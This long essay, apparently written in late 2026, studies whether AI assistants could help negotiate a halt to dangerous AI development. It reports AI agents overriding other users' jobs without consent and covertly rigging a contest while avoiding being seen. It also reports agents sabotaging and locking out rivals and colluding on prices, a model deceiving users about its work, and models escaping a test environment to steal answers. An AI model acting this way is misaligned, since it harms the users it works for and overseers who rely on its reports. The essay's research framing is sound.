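Many agents in the computing environment never did anything. In teams of four, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5 agents took at least one action, but in teams of sixteen only 10 per cent did. For GPT-5.6-sol, the figure fell from 82 to 25 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. A coalition of several dozen key people could easily have the same problem.

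Some agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so training agents only to improve the group's total might teach them to override people.

In the meal and travel tasks, at least one agent acted against the special request in 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model. Agents also made unfounded claims about people in 58 per cent of Opus 5 runs and 53 per cent of Sonnet 5 runs. Claude models judged which claims were unfounded, and nobody checked their judgments against human ones, so the exact rates are uncertain. But if Anna's assistant told her without basis that Boris was ready to sign, she might take a risk she would otherwise have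 avoided.

A more ordinary fault, agents placing orders before reading their messages, probably accounts for many of the spoiled orders. In 94 to 99 per cent of completed team runs, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. The order met the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time if the agent had seen it, and 19 to 36 per cent if it hadn't.

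Agents also often failed when they had the information they needed. When the facts came in over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent knew every relevant fact by the end for 80 per cent of the patients the agents failed to book. The agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. An assistant would be making the same mistake if it learned that all the necessary people would stop developing dangerous AI, and then suggested another meeting.

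### Which remedies worked

Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised scores in the computing environment for every team size. A lead instructed to rank jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. This comparison slightly favors the lead, because the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

A lead barely helped with group orders. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs and let only a lead place the order, 47.4 per cent succeeded, compared with 45.5 per cent when they reran them without changes. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73.1 per cent succeeded. In the clinic, better instructions were enough. The researchers told agents to give urgent patients a same-day visit, act on what other callers told them and book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and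 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5, well above the rates with either coordinator.

On the software release, Opus 5 agents did about as well as their best team with a lead once they knew the release manager's order of priority. Rival AI companies have no such manager, but they could copy the rule about unread messages with a signing system that rejects a pledge until every assistant has read the final terms and any objections.

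They could also share a coordinator, which would resemble the trusted mediator in the theory of thresholds. But Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that most systems are designed for a single dominant user. According to a summary of *Muses-Bench*, their test of agents with several users, the best model averaged 85.6 per cent, and no model scored above 64.8 per cent at arranging meetings. Grok-3-Mini scored 99.6 per cent for protecting private information but only 60.1 per cent for usefulness. A mediator between rival companies would need to be good at both, because it would have to use each company's information without revealing it to the others.

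### When users want incompatible things

Most users in *Worse Together* could get at least part of what they wanted. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a harsher test. The researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without mentioning the other agents. Each agent soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another's work, lock each other out and hide what they were doing.

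Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Agents that made peace often removed their harmful code, explained their conflicting instructions and asked a human to step in. But Mythos models often locked the other agents out before negotiating, and an apology might come too late if the agents worked for different companies.

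In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which they would test the three versions and keep the one that performed best. The agent working in the programming language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen doing so. Rust won, and the other agents gave up the code as agreed. This is surprisingly close to a binding agreement between agents whose users have opposing goals. However, the losing agents abandoned the tasks their users had given them, and those users had never agreed to a contest. If a chief executive's assistant conceded to a rival's because the rival's model did better on a safety test, the executive would want to know who had chosen the test and whether it favoured the rival.

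Anthropic also tested whether groups use what only one member knows. Four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts for the better one were spread among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running on other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. If each of five companies had seen one alarming test result, assistants running on most of these models might have let their users go on believing that development was safe.

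Negotiators also have to notice when someone is lying. In another experiment, an agent relied on four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any of them might be unreliable. Mythos 5 made the right decision about 85 per cent of the time even at higher rates of lying, while the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. The agent could in principle detect the lies because they contradicted what honest sources reported, but if a company lies about its own secret project, there may be no honest source to contradict it.

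### Bargaining with a weaker assistant

Kulveit predicted that people with weaker representatives would lose to those with stronger ones. Anthropic tested this with real belongings in December 2025. Its *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 employees each received $100 and had a short interview with Claude about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained without checking back. In the version whose trades people carried out, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, but participants generally thought the deals were fair.

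The researchers also ran three parallel versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Opus. People with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more and saved buyers $2.45. The average price was about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

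People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, and others rated theirs at 4.05, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to the outcome, so a user couldn't easily make up for having a weaker model.

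Earlier simulations found similar losses. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents bargained over cars, electronics and houses. Compared with a match between two strong agents, buyers with weak agents paid up to about 2 per cent more, and sellers with weak agents earned between 7 and 14 per cent less. The weak models, such as GPT-3.5, are now very old. As buyers, they often revealed their budgets when the seller asked, despite instructions not to, and some then paid more than the list price. A similar mistake would still be serious in talks about a halt, because an assistant would give away most of its user's bargaining position by revealing the minimum number of rivals that must stop before its user would agree.

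A more capable model isn't always a better negotiator. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested nine models in supply-chain bargaining and found that more capable models created more value in total, but that a model's developer predicted how the value was split better than its capability did. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, the buyer got 70 per cent of the gain with Qwen models, 50 per cent with Gemini and 40 per cent with OpenAI's models. One of the most capable Qwen models was the weakest seller against other companies' models. An executive would therefore need to test how well an assistant negotiates in the role it would play.

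One possible remedy, mentioned in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, is to give agents credentials so that they deal only with others of similar ability. A few rivals negotiating a pledge could go further and agree to use the same model. That would make the talks fairer but give every side's assistant the same flaws.

### Accepting the first offer

Assistants may be too willing to agree. Microsoft's researchers built a simulated market in which some agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers and others acted for businesses. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models came close to the best possible result for customers when the search tool gave them the three best matches. But all the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as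 making a better offer.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 set to use little reasoning, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers, while people made concessions partly out of fairness.

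These are mostly 2025 models, and later ones may be less likely to accept the first draft they receive. If they aren't, assistants might agree on a pledge quickly, but the company with the fastest assistant could write the terms, including any exceptions for its own projects.

### When people stay involved

Letting users approve everything has drawbacks too. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with a different kind of AI help in each of three games. The same model served as an adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on the player's own ideas, and a delegate that acted for the player. Of the participants, 44 per cent liked the adviser best and 19 per cent the delegate, but groups gained significantly more only when they could use a delegate.

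People often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions, and their changes tended to make the trades worse for the group. The delegates' proposals also raised the gains of players who weren't using one by 21.6 per cent. These results seem to count against leaving the decision to join a halt to the user. But the experimenters had told each player exactly what every chip was worth to them, so the delegate couldn't misunderstand what its user wanted, whereas an executive's wishes are much harder to state. Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest delegation with a period in which the user can veto the result, though a pledge would still need the user's signature.

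Other people may also treat an assistant worse than they would treat its user. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) analysed the games of 2,234 people who played in groups of three. At least two players had to agree on how to split 12 points. The screen labelled some players as AI, although all were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18 per cent less. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI" in their opening proposals.

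Exclusion from deals explained only 29 per cent of the gap, and worse terms within deals explained the rest. The gap was about as large when the instructions said that the AI was acting for a person. An executive who sends an AI assistant to a meeting that rivals attend in person might therefore get a worse deal, even if the assistant negotiates perfectly. This relative disadvantage disappears if everyone sends an assistant. Groups in which every player had the AI label earned nearly as much on average as groups with no AI labels.

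### Drafting a common statement

An AI can also mediate between people who take part themselves. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in 2024. Participants write down their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts group statements, and another predicts how strongly each person would endorse them. Participants then criticise the leading draft, and the system revises it. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 per cent of participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators.

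*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the revised statements won more approval and that groups were less divided after deliberation. The system gave minority views roughly proportional weight at first and somewhat more after the round of criticism. The comparison doesn't show how long the agreement lasted. Participants also had no reason to go back on it, whereas a company that has agreed to stop gains a new reason to restart whenever it finds a promising technique.

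*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents do most of the discussing for their users. Each agent interviews its user, remembers their views and joins debates while they are away. The agents write candidate statements and rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

The agents often sounded alike. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote unprompted began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all the agents had substantial notes about their users. Having more notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Opinions were more varied when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic, though there were only 33 such opinions. This is another reason to ask the users themselves before treating agreement among their assistants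 as real.

The winning statements were also vague. On a scale from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (drafted policy), two AI judges gave them average scores of 2.2 and 1.5. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but the judges disagreed about whether these still represented the agents' views. One judge preferred them to an ordinary summary in only 26 per cent of comparisons, and the other in 87 per cent. A statement that companies should develop AI responsibly could easily win such a vote, but an agreement to halt AI development has to specify which training runs must stop, when they must stop and who may inspect the data centres.

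Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had contributed through the site's own system ever revised an opinion. The weekly reminder email evidently didn't change this much. Key people would have more at stake, but they are also busier, so a system for negotiating a halt shouldn't treat silence as approval.

### Keeping promises and fixing prices

A pledge depends on assistants doing what they said they would do. *CooperBench* (2026) tested this in pairs of programming agents that shared a goal and so had no reason to cheat. On its 652 tasks, pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 per cent of the time, about half as often as one agent doing both parts of the work. Broken commitments accounted for 32 per cent of the failures, wrong expectations about the other agent for 42 per cent, and poor communication for the rest.

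Agents can nevertheless jointly exercise restraint when it benefits them. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

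A halt has much the same structure as a cartel, because each company gives something up on the understanding that the others will too. It is therefore encouraging that the agents cooperated in this way without a contract or an inspector. But everyone could see every price, so the others would have noticed by the next round if a seller had broken the agreement. There would be no such public record of a secret training run. The experiment is also a warning, because the sellers cooperated at their customers' expense, and banning private messages wouldn't have prevented it. Assistants that can arrange a halt could also help their users divide up a market.

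Anthropic's agents did badly in a repeated prisoner's dilemma even though they could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time. Anthropic attributes such failures to conformity, the tendency of copies of a model to make the same choice in similar situations. If one model advised every company in a pledge, the companies might all keep their promises for months and then all abandon them within an hour of the same news.

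Delegating may still help people cooperate. *Choose Your Agent* cites a 2021 study by Domingos and colleagues in which delegating to agents increased cooperation in a game where a group had to avert a shared loss. People may find it easier to keep a promise to contribute if an agent carries it out, for example by making the payments, than if they have to choose again each time.

### From group meals to a halt

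In most of these experiments, software carried out whatever the agents agreed, so a meal arrived in the simulation once an agent ordered it. A halt to dangerous AI development would need boards, engineers and governments to act and keep acting for months or years. Almost every user in the experiments also wanted some deal to happen, and nobody had spent months preparing to deceive the others. The worst losses were a missed appointment or a few dollars, whereas a company that stops development while its rivals secretly continue could lose its whole business.

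Some differences between these experiments and real talks favour a halt. Only a few companies may need to agree at first, and teams of four did much better than teams of sixteen. Real talks could also last for weeks, and the assistants could put questions to the real people they act for. But an assistant's success at splitting a lodging bill is weak evidence that it could get five rivals to give up their most valuable projects.

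In a better experiment, stopping would cost players money and they would be tempted to cheat. Researchers could recruit groups of five to run competing AI companies in a four-week simulation that pays real money. Each week, every player would privately choose whether to continue or stop. In half the groups, a player who continued while everyone else stopped would earn less than by stopping with them. In the other half, that player would earn more. Each player would also hold one piece of evidence about the danger, and the pieces together would show that continuing was likely to wipe out everyone's winnings.

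In half the groups of each kind, players would be able only to message each other. In the other half, each player would also have an assistant that had interviewed them and could talk to the other assistants. Players would confidentially tell the researchers in advance on what terms they would stop. The assistants could negotiate a conditional pledge, but only the players could sign it. In the third week, one company would take the lead, and its owner could ask the assistant for a way out.

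The researchers would record how many groups stopped, whether the terms matched what the players had said in private, and how many pledges lasted through the third week. They would also check the assistants' messages for false claims and leaked secrets. A smaller set of groups would receive evidence that AI was safe, to test whether the assistants would arrange a halt anyway.

If assistants raised the share of groups that stopped from 30 to 50 per cent, the researchers would need about 93 groups in each of the four main conditions, or 1,860 people in total, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Godazgar and colleagues had more people than that in their analysis. According to the theory of pledges, assistants should help a lot where racing alone doesn't pay and much less where it does. If they helped equally in both cases, players would presumably be keeping their promises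 for reasons other than money, and a voluntary halt would look more feasible.

Later rounds could give some players weaker assistants, replace the assistants with a single mediator, or add inspectors who catch half of all violations. Researchers could then run the exercise with a few former officials and senior people from AI companies. They would be too few for statistical analysis, but they might do something that paid volunteers would not, such as refuse to let their assistants contact a rival.

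## Personal assistants in use and who controls them

The agents in the experiments mostly allocated made-up budgets and appointments. Outside the lab, millions of people now have an assistant that can read their email and spend their money. The companies that sell these assistants decide what the assistants are allowed to do.

### What the products do

Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent that offers help and ideas without waiting for a request. Users connect it to services such as email, calendars and shops. *Qui pilote les agents ?* (Guillaud, 2026) recounts how the journalist Emma Roth gave Muse access to her Gmail account so it could delete messages she didn't need.

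OpenAI launched a rival product, dots, three weeks later. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. A dot keeps working after its user closes the chat, but asks for approval before sensitive actions. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), the journalist Casey Newton's dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer about a new holiday policy. It also found the lease and searched city websites to help fill in an insurance broker's form. On 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that Plus subscribers worldwide could now have dots and that companies on ChatGPT Enterprise would have them by default.

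Google's equivalent is Gemini Spark, which handles emails, calendars and reports in Google's office software. In July 2026, Google opened it to American subscribers on its AI Pro plan and to AI Ultra subscribers worldwide. Sharma (2026), in *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*, notes that it was not yet available in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria. Begeek's *Gemini Spark sort de l’ombre, mais pas pour tout le monde* (2026) lists prices of $20 a month for Pro and $100 to $200 for Ultra.

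People can also run an assistant themselves with open-source programs such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, on their own hardware or a cheap rented server. In *Your AI agent will run your errands*, MK describes an IT consultant in Bengaluru whose OpenClaw summarises the previous day's important email and vacuums particular rooms when he asks. He is also building a module to track when his groceries expire. A text file, sometimes called soul.md, sets out the agent's identity, its values and what it must not do without asking. This is close to the general character configured for one person that the LessWrong commenter wanted. But OpenClaw is only the software around a language model. If its user connects it to a commercial model, the model's owner still receives the requests and sets the rules.

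### How many people use them

Meta has given the clearest figures. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by 21 October, according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). About 25 per cent of them used it on any given day, or roughly 2.5 million people, compared with 3.64 billion daily users for Meta's established apps.

Outside estimates are consistent with this. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports estimates by the research company Sensor Tower that Muse reached 10.2 million American downloads in about 40 days and that 30 per cent of new users were still using it after a week. Meta devoted an estimated 39 per cent of its advertising spending to Muse in the first weeks of October.

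The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that more than 3 million people a week gave Muse at least one instruction and more than 4 million used it in some way. About a million people a week therefore used it without giving an instruction, perhaps by reading its suggestions. *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) dates the 3 million figure to the start of October, when Muse had about half as many downloads as it did three weeks later.

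Far more people use chatbots than personal assistants, but a chatbot that explains contract law has no continuing access to its user's accounts and doesn't send anything on their behalf. Chatbot users and assistant users are easy to confuse because dots are part of ChatGPT and Spark is part of Gemini. The number of people who use either chatbot doesn't show how many have an assistant that acts for them.

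Shopping is the most common use of Muse. More than a quarter of users shop with it, and their average purchase is over $200. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, writes that most people still have no idea what to do with such assistants, and that many try one idea from a friend and then stop. Siegler expects assistants to keep more of these people by suggesting things to do. People also have to be comfortable connecting their email and calendars to an assistant.

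None of this is much of an obstacle for a plan that depends on key people, since a few dozen executives could all subscribe this afternoon. Adoption matters more for Goldhaber's cascade, in which people infer that nearly everyone else has a trustworthy advisor. A few million people who mostly use their assistants to shop are far below that level of adoption. Owning an assistant is also different from trusting it with a company's strategy. Newton's insurance form is serious office work, but negotiating with a rival requires more trust.

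### Who sets the rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using its services for political campaigning or lobbying. They also forbid automating high-stakes actions in areas such as employment, finance, law and national security without human review. OpenAI may withhold access if it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, but users can appeal.

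OpenAI's rules leave more room for a private understanding among powerful people to halt AI development than for an open campaign for a halt. OpenAI forbids a voter to use a dot to write to a thousand neighbours in support of a candidate who wants a halt, and forbids a chief executive to use one to lobby a minister for the same policy. But if the chief executive asks the dot to find out whether three rivals would stop, that looks like a business negotiation, and nothing in the policies plainly rules it out. The requirement for human review hardly hinders the plan, because users should sign their own pledges anyway.

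The policies contain no specific rule about contacting other people's agents. They do have general bans on spam, impersonation and deceit, and on profiling people or distributing their sensitive information without permission. An assistant that listed, without asking them, which executives were privately worried would probably break the last ban. It would have to get each person's consent before passing their terms to a mediator.

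Meta wants its agents to deal with one another. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that billions of Muses in a network would get more done for people and businesses "by working together", and that Meta wanted to create this network as quickly as possible. Such a network would suit a coalition very well, but Meta would own it.

OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave when instructions conflict. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises the order of authority in the February 2025 version. OpenAI's platform rules outrank an app's developer, who outranks the user. Guidelines, which are defaults that a user can override even by implication, rank below the user, and untrusted text ranks last. A message from someone else's assistant would presumably count as untrusted text, so a dot shouldn't take orders from it. This protects the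 user, but it also means that a promise between assistants has no authority of its own, and the ranking gives the dot no grounds to refuse if the user later wants to break one.

OpenAI (2025) explained that it made as many rules as possible into guidelines, "to maximally empower end users and avoid being paternalistic", so users have a good deal of freedom in practice. But thezvi points out that whoever controls the platform level can change all the other rules. An executive who relies on a dot in March has no guarantee that it will follow the same rules in June.

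### Asking an assistant to stop its maker

OpenAI has made one commitment that suggests a dot should help organise a halt to OpenAI's own work. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, includes a principle called "No other objectives", under which the models should aim to benefit the user, not to earn revenue for the company. A dot that quietly wrote weaker letters whenever OpenAI stood to lose money would violate this principle.

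The commitment matters most when the company and the user want different things, but they may both want a halt. In both versions of the pledge game, each developer prefers a joint halt to a joint race, so each has a reason to let its assistant arrange one. Some developers have themselves called for slower development (*Attempts to slow AI and what a halt would require*). The conflict is sharper when employees, investors or customers try to stop one company while its rivals continue. That company would fall behind, so its managers would have a strong reason to restrict what the assistant may do. They are less likely to do so under a plan that recruits the heads of all the leading companies than under one that starts with their staff.

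Zuckerberg believes that Meta can build superintelligence by training ever larger models, and says the company is already working on models larger than its current best. The company that most wants everyone to have a personal assistant is therefore also trying to build the technology the commenter would halt. Zuckerberg calls a balance of power "the foundation for safety", which is an argument for giving everyone a strong assistant but not obviously one for halting AI development.

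Researchers could test for this bias without waiting for a crisis. They could give an assistant matched requests to help organise a halt, half of them at its own maker and half at a rival. If it refused 10 per cent of the requests about its maker and 2 per cent of those about the rival, about 140 of each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Readers who didn't know which company each of the assistant's letters concerned could judge whether it had tried equally hard. OpenAI allows people to evaluate its models but forbids "unsolicited safety testing", so researchers might want to ask permission first. Rival executives would have good reason to demand the results before trusting a dot to mediate.

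### What vendors gain from loyalty

Even a vendor that doesn't mind a halt to dangerous AI development may have no commercial reason to help users act politically. An assistant that books holidays earns the vendor money and offends nobody. Helping users organise against a government or a large industry would earn nothing extra and might get the vendor into trouble. If this argument is right, commercial assistants will only run errands, and people who want an assistant to represent them in politics will have to get one elsewhere.

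Meta's business model partly supports this. Muse will be free for most people, and businesses will pay a fee on the transactions it helps produce. Meta's existing apps already earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user, and it expects Muse to earn more. As a hypothetical example, a 2 per cent fee on a $200 purchase would earn Meta $4, so it would take 100 such purchases to earn $400. Whatever the percentage, an assistant that often advised its user not to buy would earn Meta less.

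Subscriptions reduce this conflict. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television its user recently bought is now $300 cheaper and, once the user approves, requests a refund. A subscriber pays the same whether the dot works on a refund or on the terms of a pledge. Companies will also pay well for agents that can negotiate, keep secrets and remember what each side has conceded, and talks about a halt require much the same skills. Vendors may therefore have commercial reasons to build most of what the plan needs, but they lack a reason to protect its political use when someone complains.

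Vendors have a strong reason to sell assistants that people can trust with ordinary work. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done, and dots went on sale with the earlier GPT-6 Astra instead. OpenAI could do this because it controlled the model centrally, whereas nobody can withdraw an open-weight model with the same fault once it has been released.

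### Refusals, security and cost

An assistant is of little use on sites whose owners block it. Amazon blocked Muse at its launch, which Guillaud explains made sense for Amazon because it has its own shopping agent and its pages are full of sponsored products meant for people. A team led by Akshit Kumar at the University of Toronto found that AI agents were less likely to recommend products marked as sponsored. Advertisers therefore have less reason to pay for placement if most visitors are agents.

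Guillaud also explains why it is hard to give agents only limited access. A website can offer them a special connection that restricts what they may do, but agents can now use the ordinary site as a person would. The owner must then either let them see whatever people can see or try to block them altogether. An AI company's security department could easily choose to block outside assistants from the company's email and calendars. An executive's private assistant would then have only the information the executive gives it.

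Assistants from different vendors may not be able to negotiate with each other. Suppose four assistants are equally popular, and each can negotiate only with others of the same make. If five executives each chose an assistant independently, the chance that all five could take part in the same talks would be 1 in 256. In practice they would probably choose different ones on purpose, because few executives at Google would confide in an OpenAI product. Assistants can use email or text messages for simple exchanges, but secure talks also require each assistant to prove whom it acts for, which an ordinary email address doesn't do very well.

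A law could require interoperability, meaning that companies must let other firms' products work with theirs. Telephone networks carry each other's calls, and a law could similarly require vendors to carry messages between assistants, or websites to admit any assistant a user has authorised. Each new connection gives attackers another way in, so the law would have to let companies refuse unsafe agents without letting them use safety as an excuse to refuse a rival's. Such a law is difficult to draft and slow to enforce. A few companies that wanted their assistants to communicate could instead agree on a common standard.

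Security is a more serious worry for key people than for someone using an assistant to shop. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists several protections, including a separate computer for each dot, rules that users can write and an independent check before a dot acts. These help to contain mistakes. But if 40 members of a coalition each had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of losing control of their assistant to an attacker, the chance of this happening to at least one of them in a year would be about 33 per cent, and that member's assistant might hold messages from all the others.

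Some evidence about manipulation is encouraging. The business professor Ethan Mollick made a version of a website for AI agents, with reasons why they might recommend his new book to their users. The newest models didn't recommend it and remarked that the site seemed to be trying to manipulate them, though a rival's negotiator would presumably be subtler.

Privacy from the vendor is harder to secure. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* acknowledges that, to use some recent frontier models, customers have had to let the provider keep sensitive content for safety monitoring. This is because harmful intentions sometimes become clear only across several conversations, for example when bad actors "coordinate across accounts". Assistants quietly arranging a halt would also be coordinating across accounts, and their aim would be to stop a company's most valuable project. An automated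 monitor might well flag this, and employees of an AI company could then read the talks. Meta plans a version of Muse whose content even Meta can't see, which would remove much of the problem if outsiders could confirm that it worked.

Cost hardly matters for a small coalition. Gwern's serious personal model would cost over $1,000 a month per person, at least five times the price of a Spark subscription. For 50 key people, that is about $600,000 a year, which large companies can easily afford. For the 10 million people who set up Muse, it would be $120 billion a year. Meta expects Muse to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If the cost of Gwern's system fell at the same rate, in a year it would be about $100 a month, still too much for most households.

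### Running an assistant without the vendor

A coalition could avoid the vendors' rules by using an open-weight model, because its developer can't withdraw it, change its instructions or watch how people use it. Such models are weaker, but by late 2026 the best were only some months behind the best closed models on public sale. An assistant built on one of these may well be good enough to find out who is worried and keep track of 64 possible agreements. That is less reassuring if the other side has a stronger model that it hasn't released.

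Some open-weight models come from companies with a stake in the AI race, including Meta, and a downloaded model could still tend to defend its developer. Outsiders can at least retrain such a model and examine it for as long as they like. But they can't freely use the best closed models to help, because OpenAI forbids people to use its models to train substitutes for them, even by scoring or correcting another model's answers. Using a dot to grade the replies of a home-made guardian angel would probably break this rule.

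Members would probably run an open-weight model on rented computers, whose owners can ordinarily read whatever is in memory. To prevent this, some processors offer confidential computing, which encrypts a program's memory while it runs and issues a signed certificate identifying the program. Rivals could also use these certificates to check that each other's assistants were running the agreed software, which is roughly what programme equilibrium requires. Members would still have to trust the processor's maker, and the machine's owner could still switch it off.

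Greenblatt's proposal, that AI companies must let outside firms retrain their models in depth, would combine the strongest models with loyalty to the user. It would require new government powers. OpenAI currently requires prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, so an outside firm has only as much access as OpenAI allows. Greenblatt's rule would prevent companies from refusing, and an executive could then buy a version of a leading model from a firm with no stake in the AI race. But a legislature willing to impose such a rule might find it as easy to regulate AI development directly.

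For a few dozen key people, the quickest course is probably to use both kinds of assistant. They could use commercial ones for research that reveals nothing sensitive, and negotiate through an open-weight model that they have tested and run on rented machines. They would need to choose the rental provider carefully, because several of the largest, including Google and Amazon, also develop AI.

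## Attempts to slow AI and what a halt would require

Whether a few dozen key people with assistants could arrange a halt depends on what those people want and what voters and governments would let them do. The evidence about this improved greatly in the second half of 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that development was going too fast.

### What the public wants

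Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63 per cent of adults held that view, 19 per cent thought the pace about right and 2 per cent thought it too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 per cent said "too fast", 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". About eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control, while a little under half said the same of competing with China.

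CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. The wording probably affects the answers. A pause "until safety is proven" sounds like the test a new drug has to pass, and the phrase leaves out that the proof might take decades.

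Poll respondents also give up nothing by supporting a halt. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes the nearest thing to a trade-off, a Fox News poll of registered voters. Eight in ten preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But neither choice required respondents to give up any of their own money. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* puts the share of the American stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 per cent. If a halt cut the value of those shares by a quarter, the whole market would fall by about 10 per cent, and someone with $50,000 of retirement savings in an index fund would lose $5,000.

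Pollsters could measure how much the prospect of market losses affects support for a halt by mentioning a 5 per cent loss to one randomly chosen group, a 10 per cent loss to another and no loss to a third. If support fell from 65 per cent to 35 when a loss was mentioned, a politician who had relied on the first figure could lose much of that support as soon as markets fell.

### From the July letter to December

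On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. A week later, staff at rival AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, that the results could exceed anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development deliberately. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

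*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) gives the letter's full text and the number of signers, 1,224. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In one early count, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, as had 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These shares understate support among the people who matter most for a halt, because the staff totals include employees such as lawyers and salespeople, and senior researchers signed at a much higher rate.

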